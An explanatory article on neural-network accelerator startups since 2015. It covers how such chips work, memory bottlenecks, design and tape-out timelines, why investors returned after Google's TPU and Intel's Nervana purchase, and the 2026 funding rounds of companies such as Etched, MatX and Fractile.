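# AI chip startups since 2015 and the difficulty of forecasting AI hardware

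## What a neural-network accelerator is and how one gets made

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that does the arithmetic of neural networks faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose processor. Since about 2015, well over a hundred companies have set out to build one, many of them startups with no earlier product. But most of the world's AI computing runs on chips from a few large designers, above all Nvidia. Larger firms have bought some of the newcomers, and others have gone public or closed.

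Forecasters of AI progress follow this industry because computation is one of their main inputs. They estimate how much computation will be available for training and running models by dividing companies' likely spending on hardware by the expected price of computing speed. In slides that Stanford posted in 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy put growth in demand for computation at about fourfold a year, roughly twice the rate at which the chips improve, so buyers need more chips, power and money.

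### Arithmetic and memory

A neural network passes a list of numbers, which may represent a sentence or an image, through a series of layers. In most layers, the chip computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight, one of the model's parameters, and adding up the products. Computing all the outputs for many such lists at once amounts to multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind engineers wrote in 2025, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

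The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count it as two operations, as Verhelst, Benini and Verma do in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs about 17 million multiply-accumulates, or 34 million operations, for each item it processes. Most of these steps can run at the same time, so designers can make a chip faster by adding more circuits. The MIT research chip Eyeriss had 168 multiply-accumulate units in 2016, and some recent designs have hundreds of thousands. Engineers usually measure this speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second.

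Those circuits need a steady supply of numbers, and memory often cannot deliver them fast enough. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it could do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Fetching also uses energy. In a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, estimated that a multiplication takes under one picojoule, while bringing a parameter from the far side of the same chip takes about a thousand. Operators therefore process many requests together in a batch, so that the chip can use each parameter many times each time it fetches it.

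Most data-centre accelerators combine SRAM, which sits on the processor chip, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. On Google's accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), SRAM delivers data about 22 times as fast as HBM, according to *How to Think About TPUs* (How To Scale Your Model). But SRAM holds very little. Google's inference chip TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of it, up from 128 in the previous generation, as Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues report in *Coco* (2026). A model with 200 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 400 gigabytes. Keeping it entirely in SRAM would take more than a thousand TPU 8i chips, whereas five chips of an older type, the TPU v5p, can hold it in their HBM at 96 gigabytes each.

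### CPUs, GPUs and purpose-built chips

A central processing unit (CPU) runs any program, and much of its circuitry is for predicting what the program will do next and keeping the data it will probably need nearby. Dean argued in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that neural networks need almost none of this circuitry. They repeat a small set of operations and tolerate low precision, so a designer can replace that circuitry with multipliers. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units and ran on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and graphics chips of its day.

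The graphics processing unit (GPU), now the most common accelerator, started as a chip for drawing images, which also takes many small calculations in parallel. It can still be programmed for other uses. Purpose-built chips have lost some of their lead over GPUs since the first TPU, largely because GPU makers have added matrix units. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of engineering notes, describes a modern GPU as a group of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. The DeepMind textbook describes a TPU in nearly the same words. At 16 bits, the peak speeds of the H100 and Google's TPU v6e are within 10% of each other. The two designs still differ in how they control the work. Each thread on a GPU can follow its own instructions, which makes the chip flexible. In a TPU, one small control unit directs thousands of arithmetic circuits, which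 is efficient but suits fewer kinds of program. Both chips need a CPU as a host.

To train a model, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs and adjusts the model's parameters. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Hardware for training is harder to build because a single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so the designer also has to produce a fast network to connect many chips. Google linked 1,024 of its third-generation TPUs into one machine for training. *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2019) notes that chips made for training can also do inference well, but the reverse is not always true. According to the market analyst Jon Peddie in *Mapping the $85B AI Processor Landscape*, most companies in the field have focused on inference and small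 devices, since training still demands so much capital.

The industry calls small devices such as phones, cameras, cars and drones the edge. An edge chip has to run on battery power or stay within a tight heat limit. Google's Edge TPU performs 4 trillion operations a second on 2 watts, whereas a data-centre server with eight accelerator cards can draw 3 kilowatts. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) plots products that draw from less than a watt to several kilowatts. A count of "AI chip companies" may well include makers of both edge and data-centre chips, although only data-centre chips have much effect on how large a model anyone can train.

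The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, affects speed as much as the number of circuits does. A floating-point number has some bits for its digits and others for its scale, and the number of adders, the small circuits that make up a multiplier, grows with the square of the number of digit bits. By Dean's count, a multiplier needs 576 adders for the standard 32-bit format, 121 for the standard 16-bit format, and 64 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format Google devised that has fewer digits so that it can keep a wide range of scales. Fewer bits also mean fewer bytes to move, so Google's TPU v5e reaches 197 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 394 trillion at 8. If one chip is claimed to be twice as fast as another, the difference may be due entirely to the number format.

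### From founding to first customers

June Paik, a former Samsung engineer, founded the startup FuriosaAI in Seoul in 2017, according to TechSpot. Its second-generation chip, an inference accelerator called RNGD (for "renegade"), was the first it mass-produced.

A chip company spends money for years before it has anything to sell. Industry sources told Reuters in February 2025 that a single version of an ambitious, large-scale chip design could cost $500 million, and perhaps twice that with the software and surrounding hardware (*OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, The Edge Malaysia). These figures are for a chip on the scale of the big cloud companies' own, and a small edge chip can cost far less. Some startups raise money on that scale. Etched (2026), a Californian maker of inference systems, announced in June 2026 that it had raised $800 million and employed more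 than 400 people, while it was still validating its first product with customers.

The architects then decide how many multipliers the chip will have, how much memory of each kind, which number formats and what links to other chips. They have no chip to measure, so they rely on simulation. Kushnir and colleagues, who work with Google's TPU designers, report that each design cycle produces hundreds of gigabytes of new simulation results. They also report that the projected advantages over the previous chip can shift by tens of percent when the team updates its assumptions each quarter. Other engineers turn the architecture into circuits, check the logic, and decide where every component and wire will go. The company sends the finished design to a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips for other firms. The industry calls this step tape-out.

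Getting from concept to tape-out usually takes two to three years for a high-performance chip on a leading manufacturing process, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI (2026) reported nine months for Jalapeño, the inference chip it developed with the American chip company Broadcom, and credited its own AI models with speeding up part of the work. The nine months ended at tape-out, although a summary line in the announcement says "from design to production". In June 2026 OpenAI had engineering samples running in a laboratory and planned the first deployment for the end of the year. It had already spent about a year planning a custom chip by October 2024 and had assembled a team of about 20, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024), though that early work may have concerned a different design.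 If AI tools can cut the design stage by more than half, new chips will arrive sooner, but the total time will fall by a smaller proportion because manufacture and testing still follow.

A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, and the foundry takes about six months to produce a finished chip. The first silicon may not work, in which case the company has to find the fault, correct the design, and pay and wait for another tape-out. Etched reports that its first version worked, and the first version of FuriosaAI's RNGD apparently did too. TSMC delivered the first RNGD chips in May 2024, and FuriosaAI said on TechPowerUp that it had the hardware fully running within weeks. Early customers received units that July, according to Converge Digest. By December, LG AI Research and the oil company Aramco were among those testing the chip, Chen reported in *South Korea's FuriosaAI takes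 on global AI chip race with 'RNGD'*.

Volume production involves more companies. The foundry has to commit part of its capacity, for which a startup competes with far larger customers. Etched's investors include VentureTech Alliance, a fund associated with TSMC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026), and Etched presents the investment as a sign of a close foundry partnership. A memory maker supplies the HBM. The foundry or a specialist firm then does the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into one working unit. A shortage of memory or packaging can delay a chip even after its design is complete. According to Digital Today, TSMC makes the RNGD chip, the Taiwanese manufacturer ASUS builds its card, and SK Hynix, a large producer of HBM, is another production partner. For Jalapeño, Broadcom handles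 the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributes the boards and racks.

Customers also need software that translates their models into instructions for the new chip. In 2024 Paik said this software was FuriosaAI's priority while it prepared to increase production, and the company expected full availability in early 2025. It announced mass production in January 2026, twenty months after the first working silicon and about a year behind the target. *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026) reports a first delivery of 4,000 units, which is a very small addition to the world's stock of accelerators. A forecaster who treated RNGD's public unveiling in August 2024 as its arrival would have been about seventeen months early.

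### The guess about workloads

A chip on sale today reflects what its designers expected machine learning to need several years ago. Dean wrote in 2019 that a project often took 18 to 24 months to get from the start of design to a production data centre, and that the chip then had to serve for at least three years to recover its cost. He said designers therefore had to predict the needs of machine learning two to five years ahead. In the 2026 interview he gave about two years for the first stage and three to five for the second, and put the horizon at two to six years, so it had not shortened despite seven years of better design tools.

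On the usual timings, FuriosaAI would have started work on RNGD in late 2020 or 2021, at least a year before the release of ChatGPT. Generative models changed what accelerators had to do well. According to the 2025 survey by Reuther and colleagues, earlier networks mostly multiplied one matrix by another, while generative models more often multiply a matrix by a single list of numbers, which reuses each parameter less and makes memory speed more important. Views on number formats also changed. In 2019 the same group treated it as generally established that 4-bit integers were too coarse to represent a model's weights. Their 2025 survey lists GPUs from Nvidia and AMD with circuits for 4-bit floating point, which engineers make workable by attaching a shared scaling factor to each group of weights.

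Even a well-founded design guess can help only under narrow conditions. When Kushnir and colleagues simulated the tripling of on-chip memory in the TPU 8i, they found a gain only for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, and only when the model had fewer than 64 sub-networks and had to respond in under two seconds. Google can reduce this risk because its chip designers talk to the researchers who build its models, and those researchers adapt the models to upcoming chips. A startup usually designs for models that other companies will build. According to their investor Kleiner Perkins, Etched's founders began in 2022 with a bet that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would become dominant, and later widened their aim to inference in general.

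Investors are again guessing what future models will need. SiMa.ai, which makes low-power chips for robots, drones and cars, raised $150 million in September 2026 for hardware due in 2028, as Dina reported in *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (2026). If customers keep that hardware for even three years, it will have to run the models of 2031.

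## Why so many companies entered from 2015 onwards

For about a decade before 2015, venture capital firms mostly stayed away from chip companies. Shahin Farshchi explained why in Lux Capital's *A Coming Semiconductor Nervana*, an August 2016 post. A new chip could cost well over $100 million to bring to market, so a startup had to sell many millions of units to break even. It also had to pay for customer support on a single product, a cost that larger firms spread over many. Around 2000, big companies had often paid hundreds of millions of dollars for startups that did not yet have a fully working test chip. Then the dot-com crash cut the value of the shares they paid with, design costs kept rising, and many young chip companies failed.

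By January 2018 the mood had reversed. Gulf News' *Big bets on AI open a new frontier for chip start-ups, too*, a reprinted New York Times report, counted at least 45 startups making chips for tasks such as speech recognition and self-driving, five of which had raised more than $100 million each. Companies entered partly because engineers could see that a chip built for neural networks would outperform the ones on sale. But investors also had to believe that someone would buy either the chips or the company itself.

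### Demand and the limits of the CPU

In 2012 a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error rate in that contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% within a few years, and that neural networks cut word errors in speech recognition by 30%, the largest gain in two decades. The paper also describes how such successes created demand for hardware. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006 but decided against them because the few programs that could use one ran almost for free on spare machines. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would force Google to double its data centres.

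One reason was that general-purpose processors were improving more slowly. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also used proportionately less power, so designers could keep raising clock speeds. After that, the power savings shrank. Jouppi and colleagues wrote that many computer architects now expected large gains only from hardware designed for one kind of work. Such gains were easy to find for neural networks. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and adding them can take a thirteenth of the energy and about a fortieth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point addition. David Patterson, a Berkeley computer architect who had joined the TPU team in 2016, spoke of "a renaissance of computer architecture and packaging" in *AI Silicon Preps for 2018 Debuts*.

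Graphics chips (GPUs) filled the gap in the meantime. Fortune (2016) reported in January of that year that Google and Facebook both used GPUs for neural networks. By the summer, Nvidia's sales to data centres were doubling year on year. Intel made the processors in most of the world's personal computers but had no GPU of this kind, because it had cancelled its own attempt, Larrabee, in 2010. Fortune noted that Intel had enough money to buy a company with the technology instead.

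### The first TPU

Google started designing the TPU after the 2013 projection and had it running in data centres 15 months later, in 2015. Google aimed for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The chip only ran inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

The chip is built around a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit integers. It loads one weight into each unit and holds it there. Input numbers then enter from one side and move across the grid a step at a time, while the running totals pass from unit to unit. Each input is read from on-chip memory once and used in a whole row of multiplications, which saves a great deal of energy. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

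Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six neural networks that Google was running for its users, which together represented 95% of its inference work. Two were fully connected networks, two were LSTMs (which process sequences such as sentences), and two were convolutional networks (common in image recognition). The team compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google had in the same data centres.

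| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 (one of two dies on a card) | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Rated power | 145 W | 150 W | 75 W |
| Peak operations per second | 1.3 trillion (floating point) | 2.8 trillion (floating point) | 92 trillion (8-bit integer) |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Mean speed, networks weighted equally (CPU = 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
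| Mean speed, weighted by Google's use (CPU = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The headline figure of 15 to 30 times the speed comes from the averages in the last two rows. Results for individual networks varied widely, and the TPU ran one fully connected network 60 times as fast as the GPU but one of the LSTMs no faster. The figure of 30 to 80 times the operations per watt excludes the power used by the host server that every accelerator needs. With the host included, the TPU performed 17 to 34 times as many operations per watt as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as many as the GPU.

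The test conditions also favoured the TPU, though they reflected Google's needs. Users would not wait, so the developers of one network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the K80 reached 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU reached 80%. The CPU ran in floating point, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that using 8-bit code on it would have reduced the TPU's best performance-per-watt advantage from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

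The GPU's age matters more if the paper is read as a forecast. The K80 was a fair comparison for 2015, but by the time the results appeared in 2017, Nvidia had the P40, which could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The TPU's peak speed was about 33 times that of a K80 die but only twice that of a P40. Jouppi and colleagues left out the P40 because it was not available in early 2015, and said they could not know how much of its peak speed it would deliver within their response-time limits. They also calculated that giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed.

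The paper was good evidence that a company new to this kind of chip could beat Intel and Nvidia by a wide margin on its own workload, on a manufacturing process no newer than theirs. It was much weaker evidence that the margin would last. The paper described differences of this size between commercial products as rare and said many successors were expected. Former Google engineers founded one startup, Groq, which Data Center Frontier described as reportedly working on a chip of the same class, with $52 million from the investment firm Social Capital. One of the founders, Jonathan Ross, co-wrote the paper.

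### Nervana and the return of investors

Intel gave investors a way to make money from AI chips, which Google's fast in-house chip had not, when it bought Nervana Systems in August 2016. Nervana was a two-year-old Californian startup that made deep-learning software and was designing its own chip. It had 48 employees and had not finished the chip (Feldman, 2016, *Intel Buys Deep Learning Specialist Nervana to Boost AI Portfolio*). Intel did not disclose the price (Pressman, 2016, *Why Intel Bought Artificial Intelligence Startup Nervana Systems*), but press reports ranged from "more than $350 million" to $408 million (Constellation Research, 2016, *Intel Makes A Big Bet on Deep Learning with Nervana Systems Acquisition*). Even the lowest figure comes to more than $7 million per employee, and Intel later abandoned the product.

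Farshchi wrote in his post, published on the day of the sale, that investors who had ignored the conventional wisdom "were rewarded handsomely". He had an interest in saying so because his firm had invested in Nervana, but founders noticed the change too. Mike Henry, chief executive of the chip startup Mythic, told the New York Times that raising money had been a nightmare in 2015 and early 2016, and that it became easier once large technology companies were looking for chip firms to buy. Venture investment in chip startups passed $1.5 billion in 2017, nearly double the 2015 level, according to the research firm CB Insights. Applied Materials' *VC Opportunities in the Rapidly Growing AI Developer Ecosystem* names Intel's 2016 purchases and Google's TPU announcements as the signals that came before the jump.

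According to a Silicon Valley Bank director quoted in Xconomy's *How Next-Gen Chipmakers Are Raising Money, Taking On Tech Giants*, customers with masses of data to analyse wanted new chips so badly that they invested in the startups alongside venture firms.

Intel's purchase of Nervana cannot have prompted the founding of Britain's Graphcore or China's Cambricon, because both already existed. But it made raising money much easier for companies at that stage. Cerebras, a Californian startup that hired five Nervana engineers, had raised $112 million at a valuation of $860 million by March 2018, according to insideHPC's *Will Artificial Intelligence Spark Chip Cambrian Explosion* (2018). The public still knew little about its chip at the time. The Nervana sale and the TPU paper more plausibly explain the companies founded later, since foundings peaked in 2018.

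### State support in China

The Chinese government was another source of money and demand. Two of the five startups with more than $100 million in early 2018, Cambricon and Horizon Robotics, were based in Beijing, and Cambricon's backers included the Chinese state. A third Beijing company, DeePhi, had raised $40 million. According to the Gulf News reprint, China's Ministry of Science and Technology had explicitly called for Chinese chips to challenge Nvidia's.

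A government that wants a domestic supplier may keep funding a company after private investors would have stopped. This can increase the number of startups even where there are few paying customers, so the number of Chinese startups is a poor measure of commercial opportunity. American limits on advanced chip exports, which began in 2022, gave Chinese buyers another reason to support local designs.

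### From image recognition to language models

Graphcore, Groq, Cerebras, Cambricon and SambaNova all started in or shortly before 2016–17. Their founders chose their designs when the leading AI applications were image recognition, speech and translation. Graphcore and Cerebras aimed at data centres, hoping to reduce the days researchers spent training a network. Mythic, DeePhi and Horizon Robotics worked on chips for phones, cars and other devices.

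Even then, designers could misjudge what customers were running. Jouppi and colleagues complained that all nine papers on neural-network hardware at a leading architecture conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, which made up about 5% of the work in Google's data centres.

A later group of founders was responding to language models and the cost of running them. Etched, MatX and the London company Fractile were all founded in 2022, MatX by two people who had worked on chips at Google. d-Matrix, a Californian company founded in 2019, belongs in this group because it designed its later chips for generative models. Naveen Rao, who had co-founded Nervana, returned in 2025 with Unconventional AI, which is trying to make AI computing far more energy-efficient.

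Their technical case rests mainly on the memory bottleneck, which is more severe for language models than for earlier networks. *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an argument by Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, that chip performance has grown about a millionfold in 25 years and memory bandwidth only about fortyfold. Nvidia's products show a similar trend. From one die of the K80, launched in 2014, to the H100 of 2022, peak arithmetic speed rose about 350-fold and memory bandwidth about 21-fold. Part of the increase in speed comes from using a narrower number format for the H100 figure. Both grew faster than Goodwin's averages imply, but the ratio of speed to bandwidth rose about seventeenfold in eight years, which is not far from the pace he describes.

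Language models have made limited memory bandwidth a much bigger problem, but it was already visible in the first TPU. Four of Google's six networks were limited by how fast the chip could load weights from memory. In simulations, quadrupling memory bandwidth made the chip about three times as fast on average, while a faster clock did little.

The startups propose different remedies. Fractile wants to stack custom memory and logic, which Goodwin claims could make inference up to ten times faster. Etched runs its chips at low voltage to do more computing with the same power and pools memory across a cluster of machines, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026). MatX promises higher throughput on language models than any announced system, and responses as quick as those of chips that rely on SRAM.

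The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Etched, also makes a commercial argument in *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*. It reasons that the large cloud companies design chips for their own workloads, which leaves every other buyer of inference hardware as a potential customer for other chipmakers.

### The rounds of 2026

MatX raised more than $500 million in February 2026. The company said only that it was worth several billion dollars, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026) reports that it had previously raised a little over $100 million. At the time of the new round, MatX expected to tape out its first chip within a year.

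Etched has the highest reported valuation in the group. Its valuation rose from $5 billion in December 2025 to $10.3 billion in July 2026, and to $21 billion 26 days later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*. The July round raised $300 million from backers including Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026), and the August round raised $700 million. Between the two rounds, Etched shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street, which then led the August round.

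Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion in October at a valuation of $6.2 billion, according to *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* (Wheatley, 2026). The Toronto company started in 2016, so investors are also funding companies that survived from the earlier group. Tenstorrent already sells servers, workstations and cards, and its customers include the trading firm Virtu Financial.

Fractile followed in November, raising $720 million at a valuation that the Financial Times put at $7 billion. In May it had raised about $220 million at a valuation of roughly $1 billion. The company has prototypes and a design but no commercial chip, and plans its first for 2027. Two public investors, the British Business Bank and the UK's Sovereign AI fund, took part in the November round. The government wants to reduce the country's reliance on foreign technology, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public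 Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026).

Makers of edge chips raised smaller sums. The Dutch company Axelera raised $250 million in February and said it had shipped to its 500th customer. By November it was in talks for another $400 million and was seeking hundreds of millions in EU grants, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026). SiMa.ai raised $150 million in September at a $1.45 billion valuation. Its founder, Krishna Rangasayee, described robots, cars and drones as the way into a $50 trillion market (Dotson, 2026, *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation*).

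These six companies' completed rounds total about $4.3 billion, nearly three times what CB Insights counted for all chip startups in 2017. But all six were founded in 2022 or earlier, so the total reflects how willing investors are to finance existing companies and is little evidence of whether new ones are still appearing at the old rate.

### Room for new designs, or Nvidia's profits

This investment may reflect a real gap in the market created by inference. The memory bottleneck is physical, and GPU makers have not removed it. Buyers are also testing the new hardware and paying for some of it. Jane Street was "pleased with the early results" of Etched's chip, according to Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026), and Etched reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts. Anthropic has expressed interest in becoming an early customer of Fractile, according to the Financial Times. Nvidia,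 the company with the most to lose, made a $20 billion deal with Groq and invested in Etched.

In Electronic Design's *Is It Make-or-Break Time for AI Processor Startups?* (2026), Jon Peddie calculated that 58% of the startups began before Nvidia's business took off. Their founders cannot have been responding to the profits Nvidia made later, although some may well have been hoping for a sale like Nervana's.

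The other explanation is that investors have seen how much Nvidia earns and how much it will pay for a rival, and they want a share. The Information reported in 2026 that venture capitalists were keener on chip startups than they had been in years because of the Groq deal and signs that other buyers were interested. The valuations are hard to explain by engineering alone. Etched's valuation doubled in 26 days, and little that outsiders could measure changed in that time except that one customer received one rack. That customer led the funding round and had co-led MatX's in February, so its purchase is not independent evidence of demand. Public funders backed Fractile and Axelera partly because they wanted domestic suppliers, which they would want even if the companies' chips were no better.

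The two explanations overlap because Nvidia's profits also create an opening for rivals. If customers pay far more for a GPU than it costs to make, a rival can win orders by selling an equally good chip for less. Nvidia could respond by lowering its prices, but it would need a new design to compete with a chip that has much faster memory. The evidence best fits the view that the technical opportunity explains why these companies exist and what they are building, while Nvidia's success explains most of their valuations. Repeat orders from customers with no stake in the supplier would be a stronger sign of lasting demand than any funding round, but Etched has only just begun to ship and Fractile will have nothing to sell before 2027.

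## The main designs, what they promised and what they delivered

The new chips differ mainly in where they store a model's weights and how far in advance their software decides what each circuit will do. A GPU fetches weights from memory beside the processor and decides much of its schedule while it runs. Most of the new chips keep more of the weights close to the multipliers, and many fix the whole schedule in advance. Either choice can make a chip much faster on the networks it was designed for but poorly suited to later ones.

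### The roofline rule

Engineers usually estimate how fast a chip can run a given program with the roofline rule, which David Patterson published with two colleagues in 2009:

*attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

The last term is the amount of arithmetic the program does with each byte it fetches. If that amount is small, the multipliers spend most of their time waiting for data, and adding more of them doesn't make the program faster. On a graph, the speed limit rises in a straight line as the arithmetic per byte increases, then goes flat, like a roof.

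Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the first TPU needed 1,350 multiply-accumulates for every byte of weights to reach full speed. One of their image networks did 2,888 and ran at 86 trillion operations a second, of a possible 92 trillion. The two LSTMs did only 64 and 96, and reached 3.7 and 2.8 trillion respectively. The ratio sets only an upper limit on speed. The second image network did 1,750 multiply-accumulates per byte but reached only 14 trillion operations a second, partly because some of its layers were too shallow to fill the grid of multipliers.

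Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handle a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and uses each weight for every token in it. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill resembles training, which GPUs and TPUs already do well. Decode differs because the chip has to read the weights again for every token.

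In *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) calculate how fast a chip can generate text for a single user when the model has 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 70 GB. An H100 reads 3.35 TB a second from its HBM, so each pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. Each token requires one pass, so the user gets at most 48 tokens a second. At that speed, the chip does two operations per weight for each token, or 6.7 trillion a second, which is less than 1% of its peak.

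Batching many users helps. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so keeping its multipliers busy would take a batch of about 300 users. But the chip also has to store intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token of every conversation. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has 10 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 60,000 tokens, or 200 for each of the 300 users. Operators therefore tend to spread a model of this size over several chips. This also generates each user's text faster, because the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time.

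Keeping the weights in SRAM avoids slow reads from HBM but requires many chips. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, which take up 70 GB at 8 bits each, would fill about 300 chips. *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023) gives the chip's capacity as 220 MiB, or about 230 MB, while *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024) gives 220 MB, probably because of a mix-up between the two units. In Groq's public demonstration in 2024, a model of this size ran on about 576 chips and delivered about 300 tokens a second to each user. The extra chips have to hold the KV cache and other intermediate results, and perhaps some weights at more than 8 bits.

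Memory bandwidth no longer explains the speed of such a system. Each Groq chip reads its SRAM at 80 TB a second, according to *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025). Even if a token had to pass through the chips one after another, reading 70 GB at that rate would take less than a millisecond, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. The roofline rule leaves out the time chips spend passing results along and waiting for each other. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of text generation, counts these delays separately from bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic.

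GPUs can also fall well short of the speed their memory bandwidth allows. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time. In the main test, an L4, a small card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of its limit, while an H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. This is partly because a CPU has to launch each of the many small programs that make up a layer, and a fast GPU finishes them so quickly that the launch time becomes significant. When Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, the H100 ran 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The H100 was still well under half of its limit, so most of the gap has other causes. The test used ordinary PyTorch software, and commercial services run better-tuned programs, so an H100 in real use probably reaches more than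 27%.

### A scale from flexible to specialised

The 2025 Lincoln survey by Reuther and colleagues arranges processors by how closely their circuits match a particular computation. In the table below, a kernel is a small program for one step, such as a matrix multiplication, and an FPGA is a chip whose wiring the user can reconfigure.

| Category | Examples | Arithmetic units per core | Flexibility | Operations per watt | When software or hardware sets the schedule | Time to rework a program |
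|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core | Ordinary processors | 1–4 | Very high | Low | While running, by instruction | Seconds |
| GPU | Nvidia, AMD | 32–64 | Medium | Medium | While running, by kernel | Seconds to minutes |
| Tensor array | Google TPU, Groq | 8×8 to 256×256 | Medium low | High | In advance, by kernel | Minutes |
| Mesh of small cores | Cerebras, Tenstorrent | 1–4 | Medium | High | In advance, by kernel | Minutes to hours |
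| FPGA | Various | Various | Low | High | Fixed | Hours |
| Custom dataflow chip | Made for one application | Depends on application | Very low | Very high | Fixed | Months |

The ratings are the engineers' judgement, and the order is not perfectly consistent, since they rate the meshes as more flexible than the tensor arrays to their left. But the scale captures the trade-off most startups offered. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2022) explains that this trade-off is possible because software can work out every computation and data movement in a typical neural network before the network runs. The chip therefore does not have to schedule them during the run.

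### Tensor arrays

A tensor array is a large grid of multipliers like the one in Google's first TPU, which holds the weights in place while the inputs move across it. A bigger grid uses each number it reads in more multiplications. The Gaudi chip, from Intel's Habana subsidiary, has a 256×256 grid that takes in 512 numbers per cycle. A GPU doing the same work with 16×16 grids needs about 8,000, according to *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration*.

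The drawback is that matrices of the wrong shape leave part of the grid idle. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that enlarging the TPU's grid to 512×512 would slow the processing of a 600×600 matrix from one of their LSTMs. The chip would need four steps instead of nine, but each would take four times as long, so the total would rise from 18 to 32 microseconds. FuriosaAI's RNGD is designed to avoid this waste with processing elements that can act as one large unit or several small ones.

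Tensor arrays have delivered more than any other new design, though mostly for large companies. Google and Amazon use them in their own chips, and Nvidia builds small ones into its GPUs. Ali and colleagues say Intel now emphasizes Gaudi less than its newer designs.

### Meshes of small cores

Graphcore divided its chip into many small cores, each with its own memory. The second-generation GC200 has 1,472 cores with 624 KiB of SRAM each, or 897 MiB in all, according to *Towards Neural Path Tracing in SRAM* (2023). Each core runs six threads, so one chip can run 8,832 independent programs. According to *AI Accelerators*, an overview by an employee of a chip company, all the cores compute on their own data, wait until the slowest has finished, and then exchange results before the next round.

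This arrangement suits irregular programs, which treat different pieces of data differently. It loses time whenever the work is unevenly divided, and the total memory is small. At 8 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would fill the SRAM of about 75 GC200s.

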